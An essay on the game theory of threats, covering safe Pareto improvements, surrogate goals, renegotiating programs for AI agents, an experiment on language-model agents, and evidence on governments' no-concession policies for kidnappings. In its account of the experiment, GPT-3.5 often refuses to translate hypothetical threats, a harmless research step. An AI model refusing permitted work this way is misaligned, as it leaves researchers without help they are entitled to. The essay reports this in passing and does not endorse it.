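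A government would find it hard to defend in public a policy of drawing lots to decide which hostages to ransom, because it would seem to be gambling with lives. It would also have to convince kidnappers that the draw was real. Publishing a record of its past decisions might be enough, without a public draw, since kidnappers could see from it how rarely they could expect payment.

### Keeping the dispute and removing the damage

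When the random rule leads to a refusal, the damage is still 90. Another approach makes the clash less harmful without changing either side's chances of getting its way. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call such a change a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone.

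In their example, two countries both want to annex a desert where oil has just been discovered. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission it trusts. Each commission can either send the army to demand the desert or use the army only for defence.

| | Second country demands | Second country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **First country demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **First country refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

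If both demand the desert, they fight a war and each loses 3. A country could also send only its leader to make the demand, with no army ready. If both do this, nobody fights and each gets 1. The commissions won't try this on their own, because a country with an army ready can overrun one without.

The parliaments can do better by giving their commissions binding instructions not to raise an army and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war with a payoff of −3. The instructions apply only if both parliaments give them. The commissions then act on the same payoffs as before, so they should demand or refrain as they would have with armies. The only difference in outcomes is that when both demand, each country gets 1 instead of −3.

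Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that the commissions never choose an option that is worse for them whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The parliaments don't have to predict who will demand what. If each commission demands with probability one quarter, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, war breaks out one time in sixteen without the instructions, and the instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

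Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* why an ordinary compromise is much harder to reach than a safe improvement. If each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will agree to a coin toss, because each expects to do better without one. A driver who expects to lose may pretend otherwise to get better terms. Both drivers can accept a safe improvement without agreeing on who would have won, because both gain from it whatever they believe.

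### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

A target can sometimes make such a change alone by adopting a surrogate goal, something it doesn't really value but lets others threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann compares the surrogate goal to a honeypot.

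*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case. Bob runs a business and lets an AI agent make some of its decisions. A competitor threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care as much about the competitor burning $100 as about it spending $100 on those advertisements. The competitor can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way and at the same cost. If the agent refuses and the competitor carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

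Suppose the threatener in the base game is committed, and the target's agent pays half the time. The table gives the average results.

| What the threatener threatens to do | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Do 90 of damage at a cost of 5 | −50 | +2.5 |
| Burn 5 of its own money | −5 | +2.5 |

The threatener is indifferent between these threats, so the target has to give it a reason to choose the harmless one. The target could make its agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of real damage, or have the agent treat the burning of 4.5 as seriously as damage that costs the threatener 5. With the second change, the threatener expects 2.75 from the harmless threat, and the target expects to lose 5 instead of 50.

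Surrogate goals don't deter threateners. The target still receives threats and pays half of them, so a surrogate goal is an alternative to refusal for targets that expect to be threatened anyway. But a refuser can use one too. Its agent would refuse to pay whether the threatener proposed to burn money or do damage, and a threatener committed to carrying out one or the other would choose whichever left it better off. That would change the payoffs in the worst cell of the base game from −90, −5 to roughly 0, −5.

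A surrogate goal works only if the threatener learns about it. A threatener that has cut off all communication to avoid hearing about a refusal policy won't hear about the harmless alternative either. It would do better to keep listening for surrogate goals while ignoring whether the target refuses. Surrogate goals also fail against a threatener that gains from the damage itself. They fail, too, against one that wants to make an example of the refuser, because burning money frightens only targets that have been given the goal of preventing it.

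*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a further difficulty, which is that only the threatener may know how much it would lose by carrying out each kind of threat once third parties react. Suppose a target pays 30% of the time. Most threateners lose 5 by doing real damage, but a few lose only 3 because the damage makes others fear them more. Those few already profit from threatening this target, and they won't switch to burning 5. To get them to switch, the target has to treat burning slightly less than 3 as equivalent to the real damage. But a threatener who would lose only 3 profits whenever the chance of payment is above 23%, so threateners whom the target used to deter will now threaten its surrogate goal.

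A target that negotiates for itself can't always get the same result by agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study players who agree to play a harmless substitute game, in which the moves are just words on paper, and bind themselves to act on the result. The substitute must preserve the original's structure, so it can change each player's payoffs only by multiplying them by a positive constant and adding a constant. They prove that when two players can also burn money, but can't pay each other, no such substitute improves a game with two different outcomes from which neither player can gain without the other losing.

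The substitute game must leave the payoffs for two outcomes of the base game, no threat and payment, unchanged. Fixing two points on a linear scale fixes all the others, so the −90 can't change either. A surrogate goal avoids this result by separating the agent from its owner. The agent acts as if it stood to lose 90, but its owner doesn't stand to lose that amount.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's model, players without agents can instead sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the game's result, much like insurance. With such contracts, safe improvements exist in almost every game except those in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

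### Programs that renegotiate

Players in a program game can build the safety device into their programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates this with two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time.

If both assistants choose slot 1, the first person gets 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and neither person gets anything.

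Each person believes the other has probably submitted a program that gives way to anyone who insists, so each does best to submit a program that always insists. Both do so, and they don't meet. Reading each other's code doesn't help, because they chose their programs before reading it.

A renegotiating program consists of an ordinary program, called its default, and a routine for handling clashes. If its opponent is not also a renegotiating program, it runs its default. Otherwise, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other. If both players could do better than that result, and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. If the proposals differ, they run their defaults. In the meeting example, both programs could propose slot 3 whenever their defaults insist on different slots, and each person would get 1 instead of 0.

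A player might hesitate to add this routine for fear that others will treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming each player is certain that a program which doesn't end up renegotiating with it will treat it just as it would have treated the player's default. Under that assumption, adding the routine never lowers a player's expected payoff, whatever else it believes about its opponents.

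The players could still disagree over *which* improvement to adopt. So each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program, and a shared rule picks one from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player then has no reason to reject a certain minimum payoff, the lowest it gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain from changing it without someone else losing. In the meeting game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and each person's lower payoff from these is 1, so both are sure of at least 1. Each player does at least as well as if it had given the other side everything it asked for.

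The theorem guarantees only the minimum. In games where the players' interests partly conflict, they can have beliefs under which they never get more than that, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

In the base game, the efficient outcomes are no threat, which gives 0 to each side, and payment, which gives the target −10 and the threatener +10. Across these outcomes, the target gets at least −10 and the threatener at least 0. Suppose a refuser meets a threatener who threatens regardless, and both have renegotiating programs. Without an agreement, the target loses 90 and the threatener loses 5. They could instead agree that the target will destroy 10 of its own money and the threatener will do nothing. The target would then lose no more than it would by paying, and the threatener would gain nothing from its threat.

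But the agreement also protects the threatener. Without it, the threatener loses 5 on each refuser, so threatening is profitable only if more than one target in three pays. If every refuser offers the agreement, the threatener gains 10 from each payer and loses nothing on the rest, so threatening regardless becomes profitable even if only one target in a hundred pays. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda identifies a flaw of this kind in the published program, which offers the fallback to any opponent willing to renegotiate, so that opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. The likely repair is for the target to offer its fallback only to a threatener that bargains no harder against programs with a fallback than against programs without one.

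DiGiovanni and colleagues' guarantee also depends on several features of program games. The players can read each other's code exactly and recognise a renegotiating program. All programs finish running, the players submit them at the same time, and nobody refuses to take part.

### Why a rival might decline

A party that expects to be spared the worst of a conflict has less reason to be moderate. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* uses an older proposal of Yudkowsky's to show how this can put off a rival. In that proposal, when a rival rejects the fair split, you offer a series of fallbacks instead of fighting, each slightly worse for both of you than the last. From 100 each, you might go to 98 for yourself and 99 for the rival, then to 96 and 98. If the rival does the same from its own idea of fairness, you meet somewhere in between.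 You both lose a little, and neither of you gains by starting from a greedier position.

DiGiovanni imagines a friendly AI proposing this scheme to a hostile one. The hostile AI is confident that the friendly AI would back down in a real conflict, and doesn't much mind conflict anyway. It expects that if it joins, the friendly AI will feel safe and demand more than it otherwise would, so it stays out. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demands, but to prove that it had kept the promise, it would have to show what it would have demanded if the hostile AI had stayed out.

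A target with a surrogate goal faces the same suspicion. In the earlier example, its agent paid half the time because refusing risked a loss of 90. Once the target knows that refusing is harmless, it would rather have an agent that never pays. If it quietly installs one, the threatener loses 5 on every surrogate threat and goes back to threatening real damage. The target therefore has to adopt the surrogate goal first and then let the agent, which minds the burning of money as much as real damage, decide how firm to be.

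The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two versions of the promise not to take advantage. In the first, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its rival had declined to take part. In the second, it demands what it would have demanded if it had *known in advance* that the rival would decline. An agent that demands 60% of a pie whether or not its rival takes part keeps the first promise. It breaks the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it expected the rival to decline. Researchers haven't settled which promise a rival should insist on. The second gives the rival more protection but is harder to check.

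Checking is easier if the threatener can inspect the goal itself. If it can verify a surrogate goal and see that the owner has handed all negotiation to the agent, it may not need to know what the owner would have done in other circumstances. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) instead uses commitments that others can verify after the fact.

Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection to his own idea, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the justification gap. A safe improvement beats the default way of playing, but a player who can bind its agent has other options too. A target able to give its agent a convincing surrogate goal could presumably give it a convincing refusal policy instead, and pay nobody. Whether it should do so depends on how many threateners will adapt, the same unresolved question that the case for refusal depends on. Renegotiating programs narrow the gap because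 a player can add the renegotiation routine to any default, including flat refusal, instead of choosing between the two.

### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents based on language models can treat a surrogate threat as they would treat a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the real-threat version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading them. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The models could only give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers for each case.

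They had to adjust the models' instructions to make the test meaningful. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement because the model always refuses both kinds of threat. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

The researchers then compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. They also trained a model directly on the desired answers. The other two methods used three steps. One prompt asked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, a second translated it into the corresponding real threat, and a third asked for a response without mentioning surrogate goals. In one of these two methods, they trained the model that did the translating.

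Training best matched the responses to real threats, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. On 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by 1% to 5%. Training changed them by about 9%, and the simple prompt by a little over 5% when the models reasoned before answering and more than 10% when they didn't. The three-step results for GPT-3.5 are less reliable because that model often refused to translate threats, which left only 55 scenarios.

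These results are encouraging for one half of the problem. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations behind current ones, and there is little reason to think newer models would find the task harder. But the experiment had no threatener, so it didn't test whether a rival would believe the surrogate goal was real, or would choose to burn money when the rival could do real damage instead.

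The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test current models for the opposite fault, such as recommending irreversible commitments that would rule out a safe improvement later. Its researchers report that the models they have tried are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a lot of background material. For disputes in which a target can do more than give in or refuse, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents extract with each kind of threat, which would add a threatener to the experiment.

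## What do real no-concession policies and experiments show?

Governments have had policies of refusing threats, mostly from kidnappers, for half a century. The United States adopted its rule against concessions in 1973, when members of the Black September group seized diplomats in Khartoum, made demands that included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin, and then murdered the American ambassador and his deputy. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) finds little historical evidence that the rule reduces kidnapping. Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking at the RAND Corporation in the 1970s and later helped families and companies deal with kidnappings, would still keep the rule for other reasons.

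This is weaker evidence against refusal than it seems, because the argument for refusal assumes that threateners know they will get nothing, and kidnappers of Americans often had good reason to expect a concession.

### Did kidnappers expect to get nothing?

Jenkins suggests that a declared policy might fail to deter kidnappers because they don't know about it, don't believe it, or don't care. Ignorance probably explains few cases. The Global Terrorism Database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, and remote tribal groups or lone individuals carried out only 18 of those kidnappings.

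Kidnappers had better reason for disbelief. *Factors of extortion scenarios* cites the American policy as an example of a target making it worse for itself to give in, by announcing that it never will and so putting its credibility at stake. But a government can hope to keep its credibility by giving in secretly. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran so that Iran would use its influence to free Americans held in Lebanon. The captors released some hostages and took more, so they still had hostages to trade. The public learned of the sales in late 1986, but the captors had seen the results long before. Jenkins adds that some terrorists believed even genuine rescues and escapes were disguised deals.

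The American rule also binds only the government. Families and employers are allowed to pay, and they and their insurers pay most ransoms, according to an overview by the political science site Good Authority. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and Jenkins thinks most were criminals after money. Their chance of being paid depends on the family or employer, so a kidnapper who reads the government's policy correctly may still be right to expect payment.

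Some hostage-takers don't need a payment. Jenkins lists groups that took hostages for publicity, to shield themselves from bombing, to scare off foreign investors, or to have an excuse for killing the hostages. If a group gains more from these rewards than it loses by doing the damage, it is giving a warning in Parfit's sense, which refusal doesn't deter.

### Three countries in the 1970s

RAND's early researchers compared governments that had responded differently to urban guerrillas. Brazil's government gave in when guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador in September 1969, releasing 15 prisoners to get him back. The guerrillas then took a Japanese consul general and the German and Swiss ambassadors, and the number of prisoners exchanged rose to 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss.

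In July 1970, the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay, kidnapped two American advisers and a Brazilian diplomat and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. The government refused and launched a manhunt, and the Tupamaros killed one of the Americans. Six months later, they kidnapped the British ambassador.

Argentina's government also refused to make concessions, but companies there paid ransoms. The guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping executives, and their demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins calls this a diversion rather than a deterrent. It is also some of the clearest evidence that kidnappers read policies and act on them, as the threatener does in a mixed population when reading takes little effort. The government's refusal seems to have protected its officials, while the companies' ransoms funded the guerrillas'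 campaign.

By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had fallen in all three countries. Jenkins credits the destruction of the guerrilla groups, often by brutal means, rather than any government's position on concessions. He argues similarly that ordinary criminals in the United States seldom kidnap for ransom because the police are likely to catch them, even though families there routinely pay, often with the FBI's help. This fits the earlier calculation that a community able to punish threateners can protect even targets who always pay.

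Italy and Colombia instead tried punishing payers, by outlawing ransom payments for a time. Jenkins sees little apparent effect from these bans. Schelling's penalty works only if it is certain, but families can pay in secret, and prosecutors and the public are reluctant to convict people who saved a relative. If the authorities punished only one payer in twenty, the fine would have to exceed 1,600 to make a target in the base game refuse a demand for 10.

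### Comparing nationalities

Later researchers had more cases to count. *Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015) relies mainly on 1,485 observations on Westerners kidnapped abroad since 2001. It concludes that nationality affects what happens to hostages but doesn't appear to affect who gets taken. Many of the kidnappings seem to have been opportunistic.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) reaches the same conclusion from 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016. They included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons. The United States and Britain refuse concessions, while Italy and France have paid ransoms according to news reports. A simple theory of deterrence would therefore predict fewer Americans and Britons on the list.

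These totals don't account for how many people of each nationality were there to be kidnapped. If a region has 10,000 American visitors and 2,000 French ones, and kidnappers take 20 of each, a French visitor runs five times the risk. Jenkins says Americans and Britons may lead his counts partly because so many of them are abroad. A few large incidents can also change the ranking. In Loertscher and Milton's data, two incidents account for 77 Turkish hostages.

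Opportunistic kidnapping can hide the effect of paying ransoms. Suppose a group seizes any Westerner it can find and learns the hostage's nationality afterwards. It receives a large ransom for a French hostage and doubles its efforts. French and American kidnappings both double, so comparing them shows no effect of paying, even though the ransom caused the whole increase. Because the group can't tell nationalities apart in advance, a country that refuses to pay makes kidnapping Westerners slightly less profitable overall, but its own citizens benefit no more than other Westerners do.

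### Comparing what happens after a success

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) examines whether kidnappings increase after earlier ones have brought concessions, using data from three groups of countries. The paper models kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate that can jump at dates estimated from the data. It measures how that rate responds to kidnappers' past successes in negotiation.

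They find that in 2001–2013, these successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the range was 26% to 57%. This is the strongest statistical support for refusing. Jenkins calls the findings robust but wants a closer look at other circumstances that might have affected them.

He also reports how often kidnappers got concessions in each group. The "concessionaires" are ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms, most of them also in the European Union.

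| Hostages' nationality | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers got concessions more often when they held Americans than when they held people from the countries known for paying. Jenkins attributes this partly to the secret deals over Lebanon and partly to other governments that made concessions to free American hostages. Either way, a kidnapper who judged by results would not have concluded that the United States refused to make concessions.

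All these rates are also below one third, the level at which threats stop being profitable in the base game. Kidnapping continued anyway, so kidnappers' payoffs must have been different from those in the game. If concessions were their only reward, a success rate of 10.7% would make kidnapping worthwhile only if the loss from a failed attempt was less than 12% of the gain from a successful one. That is quite possible for a group that controls territory and has little to fear from the police. Kidnappers may also have had other rewards, or many concessions may have gone unrecorded.

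A rise in kidnapping after a group wins concessions doesn't prove that the concessions caused it. Good Authority notes that groups that hold territory and are stronger kidnap more often. Such groups can probably also hold hostages until their demands are met, so strength could produce both the concessions and the later kidnappings. Bueno de Mesquita (2005), in *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, offers a different explanation for the violence that often follows government concessions. In his model, only the moderates accept the government's offer, which leaves the more militant members in control and increases violence, even if nobody has learned that violence wins concessions. His model concerns political concessions, and it fits a prisoner exchange or a peace offer better than a cash ransom, which militants can accept too.

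Secret payments affect all these studies. Davis and Wilner (2022), in *Paying Terrorist Ransoms*, reviewed 20 countries and found large differences between what governments said about ransoms and what happened in private. Suppose that governments that refuse suffer 10 kidnappings a year and governments that pay suffer 20, but half the governments that claim to refuse secretly pay. A researcher who relies on public statements will find an average of 15 kidnappings for the supposed refusers, and so will see only half the real effect of refusing.

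Secrecy about ransoms hides much less from kidnappers than from researchers. In December 2025, the news digest Legalbrief carried an estimate that European countries paid $125 million to free hostages held by al-Qaeda and its affiliates in the Sahel between 2008 and 2014, along with an allegation that the United Arab Emirates paid $50 million in October 2025. If these reports are right, the armed groups know exactly which governments paid and how much. Researchers need the same information to test deterrence, but they mostly have to rely on newspapers.

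### What refusing costs the hostages

The evidence on what happens to hostages is more consistent. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, 33% of those from Britain and 25% of those from the United States. The Islamic State took 16 continental Europeans in Syria and released 14 of them. It also took four Americans there. It murdered three of them, and the fourth died in captivity.

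These figures allow a rough comparison, as in the base game, between being threatened less often and suffering more from each threat. Among all the hostages in New America's data, captors murdered 41 of the 225 Americans (18%) and 35 of the 823 who were neither American nor British (4%). If refusal explained the whole difference, it would have to prevent more than three in four kidnappings to save lives on balance. Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate is that concessions lead to 87% more kidnappings, which means that refusal prevents 87 out of every 187, or less than half. Under that assumption, these numbers imply that refusal has led to more hostage deaths than it has prevented.

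That conclusion changes if refusal accounts for less than about a quarter of the difference in murder rates, which is possible because jihadists had other reasons to kill Americans during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Jenkins points out that jihadist groups murdered 32% of their British hostages, while other groups murdered 6%. The British government had the same policy in both cases, so the captors' aims, or ransoms from private sources, must explain much of the difference.

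Comparing France before and after 2010 holds nationality constant. France moved towards refusing ransoms that year, though it was still paying the Islamic State in 2014. A failed rescue in 2010 marked the change, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's data came after it. But France also began to attempt more rescues, and five of those 12 hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisal for actual or threatened raids. So the figures can't separate the effect of refusing ransoms from the effect of attempting rescues.

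The calculation also leaves out everyone a ransom might harm later. In the base game, a payment only encourages the threatener, but a real armed group can spend it on weapons. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a 2025 study by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga. They compared changes in attacks by JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, and by the Islamic State's branch there in the 90 days after JNIM received a ransom. In two instances, JNIM's attacks became more frequent or more intense. Two instances can't support a general rule, and Lohse and Nyga acknowledge they couldn't fully account for other sources of money. Davis and Wilner found no consistent relationship between ransoms and attacks in their three case studies.

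So a government choosing its policy knows fairly well how refusal affects hostages but has a poor idea of how many kidnappings it prevents. A kidnapped person's family has a much easier comparison because the kidnapping has already happened. Schwarz and the defenders of functional decision theory likewise disagreed about whether to evaluate refusal from before or after the threat is made.

### When letting an attack pass isn't weakness

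Levine and Ohanian (2024), in the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When to Appease and When to Punish*, show that whether giving way invites more demands depends on what rivals already believe. Governments that refuse concessions often argue that any sign of giving way will do so. Levine and Ohanian use "appeasement" to mean not punishing an attack, which is different from paying a demand.

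In their model, a challenger can make a small attack and then a larger one. Some challengers always make the small attack and then try to withdraw, though not all succeed. The rest are "normal" and attack only if they expect to gain. At the start, the defender announces how it will punish each attack. It then learns whether punishing would cause it a small loss, which makes it strong, or a large one, which makes it weak. It can then secretly cancel its commitment, but takes a loss for doing so.

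Suppose a normal challenger would gain 0.5 from the small attack and 1 from the large one. The defender can remove this profit with a punishment of 1.5 after either attack, but loses 1 for each unit of punishment it imposes. Suppose also that a fifth of challengers are committed and half of those fail to withdraw. If the defender punishes the small attack, it must punish every committed challenger, for an average loss of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. If it waits for the large attack, it punishes only those who failed to withdraw, for an average loss of 0.15. Normal challengers stay away in both cases, so a defender whose commitment is believed does better to let the small attack pass.

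In this equilibrium, strong and weak defenders both let the small attack pass, so a challenger can't tell them apart by watching. Levine and Ohanian still call the appeasement a sign of strength. The appeasement is harmless because the challenger already expects punishment for going further.

If commitments are easier to cancel, there can be another equilibrium, in which appeasement does reveal weakness. Strong defenders punish the small attack and weak ones don't. Normal challengers always make the small attack to find out which kind of defender they face. They try to withdraw if the defender punishes them and go further if it doesn't. The punishment reveals strength only if a weak defender would lose too much by imitating it. Suppose the large attack would reduce the defender's payoff by 3, and each unit of punishment reduces a weak defender's payoff by 4. Four fifths of challengers are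 normal, and a weak defender that passed for strong would avoid the large attack from them, which is worth 2.4. The strong defender therefore has to inflict at least 0.6 units of punishment, because a weak one would lose 2.4 by doing the same. This threshold quantifies Parfit's point that refusing a small threat proves little.

Levine and Ohanian note that, in the model, a defender already known to be strong has no need to prove it and so avoids attacks meant only to test it. Likewise, rivals who can read a target's refusal policy should have no reason to probe it with small demands. Committed challengers will still attack, as unconditional threateners do.

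The model assumes that the defender can cancel its commitment only before any attack, which limits what a refuser can take from it. For the commitment to hold in the example, the defender must lose at least 0.15 by cancelling, which is its average loss from keeping the commitment. A defender that could cancel after the large attack would avoid the full loss of 1.5, so it would have to lose ten times as much by cancelling. Real refusers can usually reconsider after a threat arrives, so they face this harder test.

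The model also assumes that the small prize isn't worth taking by itself. Its defender can ignore a small attack because no normal challenger would make one and stop there. Someone who extorts small payments would. A company that paid every demand below 1 might keep its reputation for refusing larger ones, since everyone would know the rule, but it would receive many demands just below that limit.

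Levine and Ohanian apply the model to real conflicts. Turkey met almost no response when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, yet it launched no larger attack on Greece or the Greek part of Cyprus over the next 49 years, so they classify it as a challenger with limited aims. Neville Chamberlain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia but declared war over Poland, so they interpret him as a weak defender who was still committed to punishing the second attack. These readings are plausible, but the model can be made to fit almost any conflict afterwards, because a challenger can be classified as having limited aims if it stops and as "hard" if it continues. Nobody could have used the model in 1938 to tell which type Hitler was.

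### Has anyone punished a refuser for refusing?

Soto's rival punishes a target for its policy, hoping to make it adopt another. Jenkins's list of reasons for seizing Americans doesn't include forcing Washington to drop its no-concessions rule. But kidnappers have used citizens of governments that refuse concessions to put pressure on others. Jenkins describes groups that kill some captives to make the other captives' families and governments pay quickly. The Islamic State held Americans, Britons and continental Europeans in Syria at the same time. If it expected no money for an American, it lost little by killing him, and his death may have raised the ransom it could get for a European.

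While other targets are willing to pay ransoms, kidnappers can make an example of a refuser's citizens, killing them to frighten those targets into paying. The value of refusing therefore depends on what other targets do. If none of them would pay, killing a hostage would gain the kidnappers only publicity and revenge.

Armed groups also make examples of people who refuse to pay them regular taxes. In the Good Authority overview, the political scientist Danielle Gilbert mentions her finding that rebels use kidnapping to enforce taxes. A rebel group that taxes a whole district has a reason to kidnap someone who refuses, even if it knows that person will never pay, because it would lose far more if the neighbours stopped paying too. Someone in that district therefore can't count on a firm, well-known refusal to keep him safe.

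Kidnappers sometimes cooperate in a way that makes refusing to pay less effective, even when none of them intends to punish the refusal. Jenkins reports that in some countries, criminal gangs seize whoever they can and sell the hostages to terrorist groups. A gang with a buyer loses nothing when a government refuses to pay, and the refusal may not deter the buyer either, since the buyer may want to kill the hostage for propaganda.

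None of these cases involves a coalition like the one in the folk theorem, whose members read each other's programs. Kidnappers can't read each other's decision procedures, or a government's, that well. Experiments can give players each other's programs, but the two sets of tests discussed earlier were designed for other questions, and neither let several rivals punish a refuser together. Oesterheld and colleagues tested how language models responded to surrogate threats without including a threatener, and Duclaux and colleagues had partly transparent programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma.

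Researchers could run the game with three rivals and one target as an experiment. They could assign the refusal policy at random, which would remove the selection problem in the kidnapping data, and let the rivals profit by agreeing on a punishment. Half of the rivals would see the target's policy before writing their programs, and the other half would have to commit to theirs first. If the earlier analysis is right, rivals who see a fixed refusal first should leave the target alone, since each would lose 5 by punishing it. If they punished it anyway, a readable policy would protect a refuser much less than the policy's defenders expect.
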